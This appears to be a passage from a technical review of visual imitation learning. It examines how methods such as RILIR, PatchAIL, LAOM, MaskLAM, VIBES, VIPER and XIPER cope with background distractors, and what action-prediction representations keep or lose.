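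In the clean environments, all the methods eventually performed about equally well. With white noise or masks, RILIR came close to the expert and needed much less training than its competitors. In the four-task experiment with masks, its return or success rate was within 5% of the expert's. Changing backgrounds were far harder. RILIR still improved with training and did better than the other methods, but it didn't get close to the expert.

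The clean results suggest that RILIR does better because it handles the disturbances, not because it is a better learner in general. They can't establish this, because when every method reaches the expert's level, the results don't show which is stronger.

A rough calculation shows why white noise does so little harm to action prediction. Suppose a moving leg brightens 100 neighbouring pixels by 0.3 each between two frames, a total of 30. Even strong white noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel in each frame, changes that total by only about $0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{100} \approx 7$. A convolutional encoder combines neighbouring pixels, so it can still detect the movement. But a car in the background that brightens 100 pixels by 0.3 also adds up to 30. Averaging doesn't remove this change, so the encoder has to learn to distinguish cars from legs.

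Masks usually hide information only briefly. If a mask covers a tenth of the image and jumps to a random place in every frame, 81% of successive frame pairs still show the movement at a given spot, because the spot is uncovered in both frames. A mask that stayed over the legs for a whole episode would be much worse, since no pair of frames would show them.

The order of difficulty holds only for the strengths that Li and colleagues chose, because the strengths of a mask, noise and a video can't be measured on a common scale. A faint video could well be easier than a mask over most of the picture. The background condition may also have included colour shifts and camera movement, which are part of the easy benchmark as Stone and colleagues defined it. If so, RILIR was tested on three disturbances at once.

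However, the easy benchmark has only four background clips, so an encoder might learn to recognise those clips without learning to ignore backgrounds in general. Unlike a curve of returns in the practice environment, a test on unseen clips, like that of Freed and colleagues, can show which of these has happened.

Each curve is also based on only three runs. The shaded bands are 95% confidence intervals, which with three runs should extend about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. The usual large-sample formula gives only 1.1. The large gaps under noise and masks are probably real, particularly as they recur across several tasks, but small differences between curves are weak evidence. No other group appears to have replicated RILIR or used it as a baseline.

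### Why averaging over patches did not help

PatchAIL, the method of Liu and colleagues, looks as if it should cope well with local disturbances. They argue that when a discriminator gives a whole image one score, a little noise or a small local change can make the entire image seem far from the expert's. PatchAIL's discriminator instead scores $39 \times 39$ overlapping patches, each a square 22 pixels wide. The reward is the average over all patches,

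$$R = \frac{1}{39^2}\sum_{i,j} \big[\log D_{ij} - \log(1 - D_{ij})\big],$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that patch $(i,j)$ came from the expert. Two variants also compare the pattern of scores across the image with the expert's average pattern.

In clean scenes this worked well. Liu and colleagues gave their agents ten demonstrations without actions and ran each method five times. These are returns after a million steps, with PatchAIL in its simplest form:

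| Task | Expert | PatchAIL | One score per image | One score per embedding | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 859 | 854 ± 2 | 367 ± 97 | 844 ± 3 | 521 ± 120 |
| Walker Stand | 970 | 916 ± 41 | 824 ± 25 | 886 ± 27 | 496 ± 70 |
| Finger Spin | 976 | 875 ± 38 | 110 ± 54 | 826 ± 71 | 284 ± 120 |
| Cheetah Run | 890 | 654 ± 24 | 791 ± 13 | 646 ± 19 | 185 ± 49 |

The agents with one score per image often got close to the expert and then became worse again, which the patches largely prevented. Cheetah Run was an exception. (Cloning earned only about half the expert's return on Walker Stand, so it is a little surprising that Li and colleagues found all methods nearly equal in clean scenes. They may have had more demonstrations, and they started PatchAIL, like ROT and RILIR, from a cloned policy.)

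When Li and colleagues added visual noise, PatchAIL's performance dropped severely. White noise reaches every patch, so no patch allows a clean comparison. A mask affects a larger share of the patches than of the pixels, because the patches overlap and start only two pixels apart. A mask 20 pixels wide covers less than 6% of an 84-by-84-pixel image but touches over a quarter of the patches.

A changing background causes a different problem for the average. Suppose that a fifth of the patches contain part of the robot, and that a good pose raises their scores by 2 over a bad one. The average then rises by 0.4. If the video makes the scores of the remaining patches rise and fall together by 2, the average moves by 1.6 in each direction, four times the effect of the pose. The patches that contain the robot also contain some scenery, so the discriminator can identify the agent there without learning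 anything about its pose. Wan and colleagues had similarly argued that PatchAIL misjudges images with a lot of irrelevant content.

Combining the patch scores in another way might work better against masks. In clean scenes, Liu and colleagues also tried the median, minimum and maximum. The agents could still learn with the median and minimum but tended to fail with the maximum. The median hardly changes if a mask disturbs a quarter of the patches. But when scenery fills most of the image, the median patch contains only scenery, so its score depends on the video.

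Liu and colleagues' pictures of PatchAIL's attention show it concentrated on the robot's moving parts. These pictures come from clean scenes, where the expert and agent have the same background, so PatchAIL can't use the background to tell them apart. The pictures therefore aren't evidence that PatchAIL would focus on the same parts if the backgrounds differed.

### The other baselines

Li and colleagues compared RILIR with six methods: behaviour cloning, DAC, ROT, a version of ROT with data augmentation, PatchAIL and SeMAIL. Only SeMAIL was designed for visual distractors. Li and colleagues distinguish RILIR from methods such as DisentanGAIL, which need extra recordings from both environments. That distinction does not apply to TRAIL, which was also left out, because TRAIL can build its constraining sets from the first frames of ordinary episodes. The experiments therefore show that RILIR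 does better than methods built for clean scenes, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with other robust methods.

Augmentation improved ROT in some cases but not in others. Li and colleagues suggest that it may add computation and can't cover every visual change. Added computation makes training take longer, but it doesn't explain a lower return after the same number of steps. Limited coverage is the more convincing explanation, because the augmentation came from DrQ, which shifts images by a few pixels. Training on shifted images wouldn't necessarily make an encoder ignore white noise, masks or a video.

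It is also unclear what the two versions of ROT were. Haldar and colleagues' published version of ROT already augments the images, so the plain version in this comparison was either a weakened ROT or one with less augmentation than the other version.

A more demanding baseline would have trained on images with added white noise or random masks. Both are easy to generate, and an engineer who expects them could also add them to the clean demonstrations. Ding and colleagues' later robot experiments suggest that this could be effective, since covering random parts of the training images raised success considerably. RILIR did best against these disturbances, which are the easiest to reproduce by augmentation. Its results were much weaker against backgrounds, where it would be most valuable because they are hard to reproduce.

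SeMAIL did about as well as the other baselines on Walker Stand with changing backgrounds, but it learned more slowly under the milder disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute the slower learning to SeMAIL having to learn to predict images. They ran SeMAIL for longer in a supplementary experiment, so the main comparison measures its performance after limited training, which matters for a real robot, rather than its eventual performance.

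### Where the encoder looks and which parts matter

To see what the encoder had learned, Li and colleagues computed *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects the embedding. The saliency of a pixel is

$$\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \phi_i(o_t)}{\partial o_t}\right| ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th number of the embedding. On Finger Spin with random masks, the map after 200,000 steps highlighted the finger and ignored the masks. On Walker Stand with changing backgrounds, the map after 600,000 steps highlighted the walker's legs.

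This supports the claim that the encoder finds the robot, but low saliency in the background does not mean that the background has little effect. Suppose the robot covers 5% of the image and each of its pixels has ten times the saliency of a background pixel. The map would show the robot clearly. But if every pixel changed by the same small amount and the effects added up, the background would contribute $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ to the change in the embedding and the robot $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. A saliency map also describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image, while a new background video changes most of the picture a lot. A more direct test would show the robot in the same pose against many backgrounds and measure how far the embedding moves.

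Li and colleagues also tested RILIR with parts removed on two Meta-World tasks with random masks, Hammer and Drawer Close. Drawer Close was harder and took the full method nearly a million steps. Agents trained without the inverse dynamics loss ended up performing worse, while those trained without the discriminator reward mainly learned more slowly. Both effects were larger on Drawer Close.

The version without the discriminator is close to ROT with an added inverse dynamics loss. Since removing the discriminator mostly slowed learning, the better final performance under masks seems to come largely from the embedding. This fits the view that the features being compared limit how good a similarity reward can be. The result doesn't show whether the discriminator would also help with a changing background. Any trace of the background left in the embedding could let the discriminator tell the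 agent from the expert, whereas the transport reward tolerates a cost that is the same against every expert frame.

Neither ablation isolates the critics' effect on the encoder, which may be as large as the one Giammarino and colleagues found in C-LAIfO.

Li and colleagues also note that the full method had the narrowest shaded bands, and infer that both parts make learning more stable. Three runs are too few to support that inference. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to about six times the estimate.

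### What RILIR requires of the expert and the robot

RILIR uses the expert's actions to clone the initial policy, train the inverse dynamics network and train the discriminator. Unlike PatchAIL and C-LAIfO, it therefore can't learn from ordinary video alone. Giving the discriminator actions has another drawback, because the agent's actions may differ from the expert's in irrelevant ways, such as speed in Sohm and colleagues' table game.

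Haldar and colleagues, whose method has the same requirement, suggest inferring missing actions with an inverse model. RILIR already contains one, which in principle could learn from the agent's practice alone and then label the expert's video. But it would have trained only on noisy images, so the mismatch with the expert's clean images would affect the labels.

Some methods instead learn substitute actions from unlabelled video, by finding a short code that describes the change from one frame to the next. *BooST* (2026) reports that when these methods learn by reconstructing images, their codes also describe background motion, which makes them sensitive to moving distractors. Clean demonstrations would avoid this problem in the expert's videos, but the agent's practice videos would still have it, though their true actions are available anyway.

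Li and colleagues identify two limitations of RILIR. It may not work well when the agent's images differ greatly from the expert's, which is consistent with the results for changing backgrounds. Its inverse dynamics loss may also be unsuitable when the robot responds differently in the two environments.

Different dynamics could make the predictions less accurate and also lead the encoder to keep the background. Suppose a certain knee movement took a command of 0.5 in the expert environment but takes 0.7 in the learning environment because the motor is worn. If the embedding contains only the poses and both cases are equally common, the best single prediction is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.01 each time. If the embedding also shows which environment the frames came from, the error falls to zero. The loss therefore trains the encoder to keep the background, which the discriminator can use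 to recognise the agent. Li and colleagues' example, the move from a simulator to a real arm, is likely to involve a difference in dynamics.

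## What action prediction keeps and what it loses

RILIR compares states using features that a network learned by predicting actions. This works only if the features drop the background and keep everything the task depends on. Theory supports the claim that they drop the background, but only under fairly strict conditions. In general, they don't keep everything the task depends on, as simple examples show.

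### Why the background cancels out

Suppose each image $x$ reveals an underlying state $s$ and a background $e$ that evolve separately, and the agent's actions affect only $s$. This is the formal model of exogenous noise from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. If $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $T_e$ those of the next background, Bayes' rule gives the probability that action $a$ led from $x$ to $x'$:

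$$P(a \mid x, x') = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,T_e(e' \mid e)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,T(s' \mid s, b)\,T_e(e' \mid e)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,T(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,T(s' \mid s, b)} .$$

The background's movement is equally likely whatever action the agent took, so it cancels out of the action prediction, even when the background video is perfectly predictable from frame to frame.

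The background can still affect action prediction through the policy $\pi(a \mid x)$, because the agent chooses its actions after seeing the whole image. Suppose the walker's knee is already fully bent, so it stays in place whether the agent pushes weakly or strongly. The knee's position in the two frames then doesn't show which push the agent made. If the half-trained policy happens to push harder when the video is bright, the brightness helps to predict the action. The same can happen whenever noise or a mask leaves some doubt about the movement. The theory rules this out by assuming that the data come from policies that ignore the background, but an agent still training on noisy images hasn't yet learned to ignore it.

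Even when the background doesn't help predict the action, the network can still keep information about it. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a bottleneck that limits how many different embeddings the encoder can use. RILIR's loss has no such term, although its embedding is much smaller than the image.

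Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, tested what such features contain in a simple world where the agent moved one dot around a white image while a second dot moved at random. The embedding had 64 numbers, but nearly all its variation lay along two directions, the same number as the controlled dot's coordinates. However, the encoder was also trained to make its next embedding predictable from the current one and the action. Encoding a randomly moving dot would have made that harder, so action prediction may not be the only reason the dot was left out, and a predictable video might not be left out in the same way. Ivashkov and colleagues also note that the existing theorems don't carry over to continuous states and actions with a one-step predictor, which is RILIR's setting.

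### A target that the agent doesn't move

Suppose a robot hand starts at position 0 on a line and has to touch a target, which is at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The action is the distance the hand moves. Two successive hand positions determine the action exactly, so an embedding that contains only the hand's position can predict the action with zero error, even though it omits the target.

If the agent always goes to +1, each of its frames has the same embedding as a frame from a successful demonstration with the target at +1. A transport reward based on the nearest demonstration is therefore at its maximum in every episode, although the agent misses the target half the time. A discriminator wouldn't fix this, because it would reward the agent for going each way equally often, as the expert does, but not for matching the direction to the target. RILIR's critics also train the encoder,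 but the reward they predict doesn't depend on the target, so this training doesn't push the encoder to restore information about the target.

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) define a representation as sufficient if two states share an embedding only when every action has the same value in both. An action's value is the return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. They prove that maximising the information embeddings give about actions doesn't guarantee sufficiency, even with unlimited data covering every state.

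Rakelly and colleagues also tested action prediction in Catcher, a game in which a paddle moves left and right to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random moves, froze them, and trained agents on the true reward. With the action-prediction encoder, agents learned more slowly and reached a lower return, and the fruit's position was hard to recover from the embedding. The disadvantage grew when the background was filled with ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step.

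SeMAIL's split between controllable and uncontrollable parts has the same weakness. RILIR's results on Walker Stand and Cartpole Swingup don't test for this weakness, because neither task has a separate target. In both, the reward depends only on the position and movement of things the agent controls.

### Two rooms at the end of the same turn

One-step prediction can also lose things the agent does control. Suppose an agent turns left into hall A or right into hall B, and then turns left or right again into one of four rooms. It has to reach up for a prize in the left-hand room off hall A, and down for one in the left-hand room off hall B.

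A network given a hall and then a room only has to predict the turn between them. It can give the left-hand rooms of both halls the same embedding, meaning roughly "just turned left", and still predict every action correctly, because no single move leads from one hall to the other hall's rooms. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* proves that a one-step predictor can always give the same embedding to two observations that have no possible previous observation in common.

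An agent that acts on this embedding has no information about whether to reach up or down, so it gets the prize only half the time if both rooms are equally likely. Rakelly and colleagues construct a similar example in which merging two states halves the optimal return. Requiring the embedding to also predict the immediate reward doesn't help in their example, because the two states have the same immediate reward and differ only in what the agent should do next.

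A similarity reward has the same problem. If the expert always turns left twice, an agent that turns right and then left ends up in the wrong room, but its embedding there matches the expert's. Only the frame in the hall lowers its reward.

This is probably less of a problem for the walker. The same push on a leg has a different effect when the foot is on the ground, so accurate action prediction requires some information about the whole posture. That may still not be all the information the task needs.

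### Predicting across several steps

The merged rooms get different embeddings if the network has to predict the *first* turn from the starting point and the final room. The first turn was left if the final room is the left-hand room off hall A, and right if it is the left-hand room off hall B. If the two rooms shared an embedding, the network could predict the first turn no better than chance, with a loss of one bit per prediction.

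PPE, an algorithm from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, uses this idea to explore. It runs many fixed sequences of actions and trains a classifier to predict from the final image which sequence produced it. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, PPE treats them as leading to the same state and discards one. With $S$ underlying states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound on the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as $S^2A^2H$ and doesn't include the number of possible backgrounds.

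The guarantee requires that there are finitely many underlying states, that each image reveals its state, and that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the ideal answer. The dynamics must also be almost deterministic, with transition probabilities within about $1/(4SH)$ of a deterministic model. For $S = 100$ states and $H = 50$ steps, that tolerance is 0.00005.

In the combination lock test, the agent had to find a sequence of correct actions while irrelevant bits flipped at random. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. An otherwise similar method with one-step action prediction failed at every length tested, including five steps, even with 500,000 episodes.

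Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, is closer to what a neural network can do in practice. It takes two observations up to a set number of steps apart and predicts the first action taken between them. With its bottleneck, it provably recovers the smallest state that contains everything needed to control the agent. The proof assumes that the controllable part has deterministic dynamics and that any state can be reached from any other within a bounded number of steps. When Lamb and colleagues tried a one-step model on a robot arm, it merged three positions that were far apart, as the theory predicts.

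AC-State solves the problem with the rooms but not the one with the target. Its state includes things the agent can move and things that can block the agent, such as an obstacle in front of an arm. The target in Reacher is neither, so a perfect AC-State encoder would discard it.

### When the actions are missing

So far the network has had true actions to predict. The substitutes that some methods infer from ordinary video are called *latent actions*. In LAPO, a standard method, one network looks at two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and produces a latent action $z_t$. A second network predicts the later frame from $o_t$ and $z_t$, and both train to minimise

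$$\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

The latent action therefore has to encode whatever can't be predicted about the second frame from the first. This is mostly the robot's movement when the backdrop is plain, but when a video plays behind the robot, much of it is the video's next frame. Encoding the background helps a model predict the next image, but not the true action.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm latent action learning on four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changing robot colours. They learned latent actions from 5,000 recordings per task and trained a policy to copy those actions. They then used a small number of recordings with true actions to translate the policy's output into motor commands.

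These distractors don't depend on the robot's actions, so the researchers' term "action-correlated" is misleading. The expert policies chose actions from physical states and never saw the distractors, which the researchers added afterwards when they drew the images. The background changes over time, so a change in the picture could come from the background or from the robot's movement. A distractor that did depend on the actions, such as the robot's shadow, would be a different test.

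Their modified method, LAOM, predicts across up to ten steps, no longer reconstructs images, randomly alters its training images, and enlarges the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. Together, these changes reduced the error in recovering true actions from latent ones by a factor of eight, and multi-step prediction alone halved it. But the policy performed at most twice as well as before, and only slightly better than one trained by cloning the few labelled recordings directly. The larger latent action has room for the true action but still contains the background, so the policy has to learn to copy a lot of irrelevant information.

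Using a few true actions while learning the latent actions helped much more. Nikulin and colleagues took these from the labelled recordings that the last stage needs anyway, at most about 2.5% of the data, and improved performance about 4.2-fold on average. With the full 2.5%, the policy achieved 0.44 of the return of a policy cloned from all the data with true actions. They tuned the methods using the true actions throughout, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what an engineer without those actions should expect.

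They also trained decoders to reconstruct images from each encoder's representations. A multi-step network trained on true actions had discarded the background and the robot's colour, in line with the theory, while LAOM's encoder had kept both, even when trained with labels. However, a network trained to predict actions using only the few labelled recordings was less accurate on unseen background videos than LAOM with the same labels, so discarding the backgrounds in the training data doesn't ensure that an encoder will ignore new ones.

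If RILIR's inverse model is trained only on noisy practice, it could mislabel a clean video of the expert. Nikulin and colleagues' results suggest that including the unlabelled video in training could help, although they didn't test this kind of mismatch.

### Counting only the robot's pixels

If reconstruction forces the latent action to describe the background, one remedy is to stop scoring the background. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use an existing segmentation program, SAM 2.1, to mark the robot's pixels in every frame. Someone draws a box around the robot in the first frame, and the program follows it from there. Their method, MaskLAM, keeps LAPO's two networks but changes the loss to

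$$\frac{1}{\|M_{t+1}\|_1}\,\big\| M_{t+1} \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $M_{t+1}$ is 1 on the robot's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Errors in the background no longer count, so the latent action gains nothing by describing it. MaskLAM also gives the mask to the networks as an extra input and predicts across up to ten steps.

Fechner and colleagues rendered the same recorded trajectories twice, once in a clean scene and once with distractors. The actions are identical, so any drop in the quality of the latent actions must come from the distractors. On Meta-World, LAPO's error in recovering the true actions rose from 0.07 to 0.31, while MaskLAM's rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. An error of 1 is what you would get by always guessing the average action.

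The next table shows the resulting policies' performance as a share of the expert's, measured by return on four Control Suite tasks and by success rate on ten Meta-World tasks. Testing used new background clips. LAPO-Slots divides the scene into objects and learns from the object that best predicts the actions.

| Method | Control Suite, clean | Control Suite, distractors | Meta-World, clean | Meta-World, distractors |
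|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LAPO-Slots | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LAOM with true labels | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

MaskLAM did much better than LAPO when distractors were present, and it needed no true actions while learning the latent ones. On the Control Suite, LAOM with labels still did considerably better than MaskLAM, although the two methods recovered true actions about equally well. Fechner and colleagues suspect that latent actions learned with labels work better when the policy's own mistakes lead it to unfamiliar states.

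Erasing the background from the input worked about as well as leaving it out of the loss. This supports the simpler idea of segmenting the robot and comparing only its pixels, at least where a segmentation program can find the robot reliably. The masks didn't have to be exact. MaskLAM still had lower action error on Meta-World than LAPO and LAPO-Slots when the masks were shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels.

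But a mask around the robot also leaves out the target. This does little harm in MaskLAM because the latent actions serve only as labels, and the policy that learns to copy them receives the whole image. RILIR uses the same embedding to identify the action and to measure how close the agent is to the expert, and measuring closeness can require information about the target that identifying the action does not.

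*BooST*, which learns reusable robot skills, avoids image reconstruction by training its codes to reproduce true action sequences. This requires recorded actions, which are available in robot recordings but not in ordinary video.

### Keeping what predicts reward

A rival approach keeps only the differences between states that affect current or future reward. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states discards a background video, because the video affects neither the reward nor the results of actions. It keeps the target in Reacher, because moving the target changes which arm positions earn reward. It also separates the two left-hand rooms, because the same reach has different results in each.

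VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, learns a latent $z_t$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\log \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid \text{full history})} + \log p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

The last term requires the latent to predict the reward $r_t$. In the fraction, $p$ predicts the next latent from the current one and the action, while an adversary $q$ predicts it from everything the agent has seen and done. If the adversary does better, the current latent has lost information that helps predict the next one. The formula doesn't penalise extra information, so VIBES limits how much the latent can hold by adding a little fixed noise to it.

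On Reacher with distractors, VIBES earned a return of 930, compared with 598 for the best earlier method tested. Freed and colleagues suspect that VIBES did better because it has to keep the target's position, which determines the reward. Their ablations support the idea that what the latent has to predict matters. The agent still earned 925 without the adversary, but only 360 when they replaced the adversarial term with image reconstruction.

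The criterion doesn't guarantee good results. VIBES scored 574 on Walker Walk, below the 744 scored by CoRe, an earlier method. DBC, an older bisimulation method, averaged only 68 over the six tasks.

An imitating agent can't use this approach directly because it never receives the true reward. Using the similarity reward instead would make the encoder preserve whatever corrupts that reward. Suppose the walker earns −0.2 in front of a dark part of the video and −0.6 in the same pose in front of a bright part. The two states have different rewards, so they aren't bisimilar, and the encoder has to keep the brightness.

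A discriminator that always recognises the agent causes the opposite failure. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, every practice frame then earns zero. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* proves that when all observed rewards are zero, merging every state into one satisfies the definition of bisimulation. Between these extremes, the reward changes as the discriminator trains, and Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their representation has to be relearned when the reward changes. When Wan and colleagues tried to guide SeMAIL with its discriminator's output, it barely beat random actions, which suggests that this difficulty is real.

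Predicting the future doesn't require a reward, and Rakelly and colleagues prove that embeddings which keep all the information useful for predicting later embeddings are sufficient for any task. But these embeddings keep a predictable video as well as the target. A target and a photograph behind the arm both stay still whatever the agent does, so identifying which one matters requires a reward or someone who knows the task.

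The expert's actions do contain this information. In the example of the hand on a line, the expert moves right exactly when the target is on the right, so predicting the expert's action from a *single* frame requires the target's position. Adding a behaviour cloning loss to the encoder could therefore restore the information that inverse dynamics loses. But that loss would train only on clean images, so the encoder might still fail to find the target in a noisy one. Rakelly and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning may fail to find the best policy even when the features can express it.

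## Rewards from models that predict expert behaviour (FORM to DiTaR)

A model can also learn from the expert's recordings to predict what usually happens next, while inverse dynamics predicts the action between two frames. The agent can then earn a reward for making those predictions come true. This avoids training a classifier to tell the expert from the agent, a task that becomes too easy when the background changes. But the model still has to make sensible predictions in scenes that weren't in its training data.

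### Two models in place of a discriminator

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, introduced FORM, the Future Observation Reward Model. FORM trains one model on the expert's recordings and another on the agent's own practice. Each predicts the next observation from the current one, without the action. If $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities under the expert model and the agent model, the reward for going from $x$ to $x'$ is

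$$r = \log p_E(x' \mid x) - \log p_A(x' \mid x).$$

The first term rewards the agent for doing what the expert would do, and the second keeps it from repeating only the expert's most common moves. With perfect models, the expected total reward is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's observation sequences and the expert's, so it is highest when the two match.

An ideal discriminator that sees both observations would have the raw score

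$$\log\frac{p_E(x, x')}{p_A(x, x')} = \log\frac{p_E(x' \mid x)}{p_A(x' \mid x)} + \log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_A(x)} .$$

The last term, which FORM leaves out, compares how often the expert and the agent are in $x$. If $x$ contains something that never appeared in the demonstrations, this term is very negative whatever the agent does next.

That helps only if the expert model generalises well. Suppose a lamp is off in every demonstration and on throughout practice. A model could fit the demonstrations perfectly by learning either "the lamp stays as it is" or "the lamp is off", but only the first rule predicts the lamp correctly during practice. If a model that has learned the second rule predicts a brightness of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true brightness is 1, the error lowers the reward by $1/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 50$ at each step. This constant loss wouldn't change which policy is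 best. The greater danger is that the lamp also disturbs the model's predictions of the robot's movement.

### Irrelevant bits in the state

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 Control Suite tasks, using physical states instead of images. They appended 8 or 16 irrelevant bits to each state and kept them fixed throughout each episode. In the demonstrations, the bits came from a pool of between 1 and 1,000 patterns. During practice, any pattern could occur, but the physics and the task stayed the same. The policy also received the bits, so the agent had to act despite the distractors as well as learn from the reward.

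Without the bits, FORM did about as well as a carefully regularised version of GAIL that doesn't use the expert's actions. With 8 bits, FORM maintained its performance with as few as ten patterns in the pool, by which point GAIL's had dropped considerably. With 16 bits, GAIL got worse even with 100 patterns, while FORM still did well on most tasks. Humanoid Stand was an exception, but FORM already trailed GAIL there without the bits, with a return of 705 compared with 856.

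Ten patterns are a tiny share of the 65,536 that 16 bits allow, but the chance that a given bit has the same value in ten random patterns is 0.2%. The expert model therefore has examples of nearly every bit being on and being off, and can learn that each bit keeps its value. With a single pattern, every bit is constant across all the demonstrations, like the lamp. The walker's clean demonstrations correspond to a pool of one pattern, which is outside the range where FORM was reliably robust.

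The bits were also easier to predict than a video because they never changed within an episode. Jaegle and colleagues expected images to require larger models and to bring further difficulties. They also found that the expert model's training likelihood did not reliably predict how well the agent would imitate, so an engineer has to train the agent to evaluate the model.

### Rewarding likely videos

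*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to images. Its method, VIPER, compresses each frame into a grid of codes and trains a transformer, using only expert videos, to predict the next frame's codes from earlier ones. The agent's reward is the log-probability that the transformer assigns to the agent's next frame.

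VIPER has no model of the agent, so its reward favours the most probable behaviour over typical behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, although a typical one has about 400 tails. With log-probability as the reward, all heads would receive $1{,}000 \log 0.6 = -511$, while a typical sequence would receive about −673. FORM's second term corrects this by adding 673 to the expected reward of an agent that behaves like the coin and nothing for an agent that always produces heads. VIPER instead adds a bonus for exploring new situations, which is a cruder substitute.

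Doing nothing is often the most predictable behaviour. On one set of robot-arm tasks, VIPER's model gave high probabilities to videos in which the arm stood still, and agents trained on that reward hardly moved. Predicting every fourth frame instead of every frame helped, because the expert's arm moves noticeably over four frames.

VIPER performed nearly as well as the expert on 15 Control Suite tasks without using their true rewards, but the agent acted in the same scenes as the expert. In recordings of the video game Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored against the agent, the scoreboard showed a number that was not in the recordings. This small visual difference made the reward noisier and the agent's play more erratic. Covering the scoreboard when training the model made the agent's play more stable, but the engineers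 had to know that the scoreboard was the problem and that its position on the screen was fixed.

A video behind the walker would affect much more of the image. VIPER's model represents a Control Suite frame with 64 codes, and a walker covering 5% of the frame would take up about three of them. If unfamiliar scenery made the log-probability of each of the other 61 codes vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 8, which the walker's three codes would have to outweigh.

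Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that VIPER's reward fell sharply even on expert videos from the same tasks that its model hadn't trained on. They proposed rewarding certainty instead of likelihood. Their diffusion model produces a possible next frame from the last two. The reward is minus the estimated entropy of these predictions,

$$r = -H\big(p_E(\cdot \mid x_{t-2}, x_{t-1})\big),$$

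so it is high when the model is sure what the expert would do next. Huang and colleagues chose this because their model's predictions varied less after expert frames than after frames of random behaviour. An unfamiliar background could also make the model less certain, in which case good behaviour in front of it would lose reward.

In the paper's tests, Diffusion Reward improved on the best competing method by 38% on Meta-World and 35% on a simulated robot hand. It also included an exploration bonus and a sparse task reward, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Performance fell sharply on two robot-hand tasks when the task reward was removed. The learned reward therefore helped the agent succeed, but it didn't reliably specify what counted as success.

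*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested Diffusion Reward on the Distracting Control Suite, which varies the background behind the agent. The agents also received the ordinary task reward at every step. Adding Diffusion Reward reduced the return on Walker Walk from 640 to 28 but raised the return on Hopper Stand from 646 to 776. The Walker Walk result shows that a learned reward can ruin training even when the agent also receives the true reward. There was no comparison with a clean scene, so we can't tell whether the background caused the drop.

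### Translating the agent's images

One way to deal with an unfamiliar scene is to convert it into a familiar one before computing the reward. XIPER, the June 2026 method of *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, trains a network $T$ to turn images from the learning environment into images that look like the expert environment. VIPER's model then scores the result:

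$$r_t = \log p_E\big(T(o_t) \mid T(o_{t-k}), \dots, T(o_{t-1})\big),$$

with a context of $k = 16$ frames and an exploration bonus on top.

There are no paired images of the same pose in both environments, so the translator learns from unpaired recordings of random behaviour, 50 episodes from each environment. Its outputs have to look like images from the expert environment while staying close to the originals. Random behaviour should produce similar poses in both environments, which leaves appearance as the main difference. If the recordings from the expert environment were expert videos instead, most of their frames might show a standing walker while most of the agent's showed a slumped one. The translator could then match the two sets by turning slumped walkers into standing ones, and the agent would earn a high reward for lying down.

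XIPER's experiments trained policies in the altered environments, from images alone and without the task reward. In eight Control Suite tasks the expert was orange and the agent grey, and in three the agent had a thicker body. Averaged over three runs, XIPER achieved higher returns than VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks. VIPER did reasonably well after the colour change even without a translator, but its performance collapsed when the body changed. The adversarial methods did poorly in both cases, although they used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as XIPER.

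Some tasks require accurate translation. With moderately worse translations, agents still did well on movement tasks that tolerate small errors, but failed completely at balancing a pole, where a small error in the pole's angle matters. Random play may also never reach the poses that a difficult task requires. For the walker in front of a video, the translator would have to remove thousands of different background images while preserving the pose. The experiments changed only the robot, so they don't show whether a translator can do this.

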